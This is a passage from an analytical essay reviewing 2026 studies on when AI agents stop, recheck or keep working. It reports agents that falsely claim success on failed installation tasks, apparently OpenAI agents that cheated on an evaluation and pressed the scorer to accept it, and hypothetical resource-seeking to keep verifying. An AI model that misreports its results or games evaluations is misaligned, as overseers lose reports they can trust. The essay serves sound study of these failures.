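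Removing rechecks is a better way to test whether they are needed. Long and colleagues collected a model's past rechecks and labelled each one according to whether it had corrected anything. When the model began a new recheck, a program looked up similar cases and, if most of them had been unnecessary, inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% while maintaining accuracy. The circumstances of a recheck therefore helped predict whether it was worth making, and the models weren't making full use of that information.

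### Searching with a broken tool

Agents that use tools can also fail to stop when their tools have become useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on factual questions, using a search tool that the experimenters could break so that it returned unrelated paragraphs. The experimenters also asked most of the agents whether each result was useful. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so the agent didn't see the question or its own answer when it continued the task.

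The seven agents called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, did so in only one of 284 cases. When the experimenters made it answer at that point, it was right in 114 of the 284.

This behaviour fits more than one kind of agent. The original prompt mentioned no limit or price, so a capped maximiser had little reason to stop searching. An agent that stops only when it is 95% likely to be right would also continue, because its chance was about 40% and a broken tool couldn't raise it. Telling the smaller models they had eight actions made them answer, but mostly on the last one. Doubling the limit moved their answers to the sixteenth action and roughly doubled their tool calls, without improving their success rate.

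Penalising each search separates the possibilities better. The experiment deducted 0.05 per call and awarded 1 for a correct answer. For the three smaller models, answering after five useless results succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing to search succeeded at most 7% of the time. A maximiser that knew these odds would stop searching even without the penalty, but the smaller models still waited for the deadline. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, took some account of the evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 now answered almost every question regardless of what it had found.

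Writing the rule "answer after five useless results" into the prompt only partly worked. When a program enforced the rule, every model succeeded more often with a broken tool. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, so results from smaller models may not carry over to stronger ones.

### Stopping too soon

The list of agent failures in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes both continuing after the task is complete and stopping before it is. Stopping too early was common in *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 51 tasks. Each agent had to install published research software on a blank machine so that a particular experiment would run. A hidden test then ran a short version of the experiment.

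Of the 255 runs, 181 failed. In 102 of the failures, the agent itself decided to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success.

| Model | Failed runs | Agent chose to stop | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 37 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 45 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47 | 42 | 17 |

At most 73 of the 133 reports of success, or 55%, were right, because only 74 runs passed and in one of those the agent claimed only partial success. An agent with calibrated credences that reported success only when its credence was above 95% would have been right at least 95% of the time on average.

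In 86 of the 102 cases, the agent ran a meaningful test before it stopped, but the test was too weak or had the wrong target. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. It wrote a test that used a toy model, and reported success when the test passed. But the paper's experiment also needed a software library that the agent hadn't installed. The test couldn't detect this, so repeating it would have made the agent more confident without improving the installation.

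The instructions may be partly to blame, since they told the agents to run "a simple test" and write a summary. The same benchmark also showed signs of the opposite error. After a command failed, agents in failed runs kept waiting or retrying 56.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% in successful runs.

### When confidence is a poor stopping signal

A model's confidence can control its behaviour even when it is a poor guide to whether the model is right. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) studies a small model that chooses among listed options. The model passes its input through the same layers up to eight times and can give a probability for each option after every pass. From the first pass to the eighth, its average confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on right answers, but also from 0.57 to 0.66 on wrong ones.

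Accuracy hardly improved after the fourth pass, while confidence kept rising. By the eighth pass, about one in five of the model's mistakes had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a 0.9 threshold would have accepted them. A broomstick with this flaw could reach its threshold by thinking about the same dipstick reading again. In simulations, stopping at a set confidence did no better than using a fixed number of passes. The underlying model also had a built-in exit gate, a component that estimates when to stop. Using the gate kept accuracy at 72.0% with an average of 4.5 passes instead of eight.

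Confidence was an even worse guide in Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*. They trained a vision-language model to draw a box around a described object, look at the result and redraw the box up to twice. They also asked the model whether each box was right. Its confidence correlated only weakly with how well the box fitted (about 0.22), and averaged about 0.40 even though most boxes were correct.

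| Stopping rule | Accuracy after supervised training | Accuracy after further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first box | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Stop at confidence 0.5 | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| Stop at confidence 0.9 | 66.7% | 74.7% |

The higher threshold was worse because it made the model redraw more boxes, and redrawing ruined good boxes more often than it fixed bad ones. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent makes good use of what it learns, and this model often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

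*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports a similar loss on 500 grade-school mathematics problems, in a setting meant to strain the method. Continuing until confidence reached 0.85 left 56.2% of the solutions valid, compared with 70.0% when the model repaired nothing. A rule that accounted for the verifier's errors left 72.2% valid with fewer than half as many rounds of repair, though its advantage over no repair was within the margin of error. In both studies, deciding well when to stop required judging whether another attempt would help, which a confidence level alone couldn't show.

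### Letting an outside verifier authorise stopping

If an agent's confidence is unreliable, a separate program could decide when the agent may declare its task complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which the agent submits a certificate with its answer. The certificate links each part of the answer to entries in a log of the agent's tool calls and names the calculation that turns those entries into the answer. For example, it might cite a dipstick reading taken from the cauldron at 12:55.

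The verifier follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. It checks that the certificate covers everything the task requires, and that the log entries exist, record successful calls and concern the right object and time. It then repeats the calculation. If any step fails, the verifier returns the reason and the agent has to continue.

Liu first tested the method on 36 synthetic tasks, with eight planted faults in each. The agent should not have declared completion in any of the 288 faulty cases. The verifier allowed completion in none of them, while the main comparison, a critic based on an existing agent system, allowed it in 252. A language model that read the full record allowed it in 56 and also held back 18 of the 36 faultless answers, all of which the verifier accepted. However, the test favours the verifier because Liu designed the faults to match the requirements it enforces.

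A second experiment let agents continue after a rejection. Of the 66 runs that started from an unfinished task, none ended too early with the verifier, compared with 40 with the existing system's controller. Across all 132 runs, including those that started with enough evidence, 97 reached a supported answer with the verifier and 92 with the controller. Runs with the verifier used about 4,650 more tokens on average.

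This approach replaces a success-probability threshold with a list of requirements. An agent that has met them may stop, however unsure it is. But the guarantee depends on the list being adequate and the log being accurate. The agents in DeployBench failed largely because they tested for the wrong thing, and Liu's method leaves the designer to choose what to test for. The method also needs a separate rule for giving up, since a rejected certificate doesn't show that the task is possible. Liu's second experiment limited each run to four decisions and three additional tool calls.

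### What could explain the pattern

Habit seems the best explanation for why models needlessly recheck easy problems. According to Long and colleagues, language models reflect occasionally after their initial training and much more often after reinforcement learning. If phrases like "let me double-check" often appear in successful attempts, training could reinforce them even where they don't help. Habit could also explain why models stop after a single passed test, because many of the people whose work they learned from do the same.

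Most training doesn't penalize token use, which helps explain why this habit persists. But the lack of a penalty can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that can check its work without penalty should do so when it would help. GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs in DeployBench lasted 5.8 minutes on average, although every task allowed at least ten.

Poor calibration could make an agent stop too soon if it is overconfident, or continue too long if it is underconfident, as the vision-language model was about its correct boxes. Some agents also didn't act on their own estimates. In the search experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's stated probabilities favoured answering immediately at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

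The idea that models aim for certainty fits the evidence worst. An agent with that goal would look for independent evidence, but when the model rechecked in the mathematics study, it mostly went over its own work again. Zhang and colleagues also offered agents a second search tool that worked, but described it as slower and more expensive. By the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to it on 17% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 49%, though two newer Qwen models switched at the first useless result.

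*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a possible counterexample. OpenAI agents found a way to cheat on an evaluation, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. However, they may have wanted the score rather than certainty about it.

Young therefore seems right that current models don't generally pursue certainty. Calling them satisficers is a stronger claim, because a satisficer applies some standard of what is good enough. On single questions, models act as if they had an imprecise threshold. Over longer tasks, when the smaller agents stop depends heavily on deadlines and prompts, so they are poor examples of either a threshold agent or a capped maximiser that weighs the downsides of continuing. There is much less evidence about the strongest models.

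### Wasted tokens and resource-seeking

A model that writes 10,000 tokens when 8,000 would do, or a program stuck in a loop, uses extra computing power but doesn't gain control of any. The AI in Bostrom's paperclip scenario acquires things that let it do more later, such as infrastructure for further checks, so excess checking shouldn't be treated as an early form of that scenario. An agent would be acting more like Bostrom's AI if it requested a longer time limit, or gained access to another machine, so that it could keep verifying a finished task. The smaller models in the search experiments used the extra actions they had, but that doesn't show that they would have tried to get more.

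The same experiments can't rule out resource-seeking. The mathematics models could only write text, and the search agents had a few tools and at most sixteen actions. DeployBench gave its agents between ten minutes and an hour, and they left most of the work unfinished. An agent that would seize extra resources if it could and one that wouldn't would behave the same under these limits, so seeing no resource-seeking shouldn't change anyone's credence in either possibility.

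Limited ability could also hide the difference, as Young's commenter suggested. A capped maximiser rejects drastic plans that are likely to fail, so a weak one might stop because it has no good plan. DeployBench slightly supports the idea that more capable models persist longer. The two weakest models chose to stop in 62% and 89% of their failed runs, compared with 48% and 19% for the two strongest. But those agents were persisting with unfinished work, which is different from repeatedly verifying finished work.

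A more informative experiment would start with a task that the agent has finished and probably done correctly, then offer it several further checks. Some would require a larger budget or new permissions, and the experiment would vary the resources each check uses. A capped maximiser would run more checks as they used fewer resources. An agent with a stopping rule would decline them all once its estimated probability of success had passed the threshold. An agent acting from habit might rerun the same test regardless of the resources it used.
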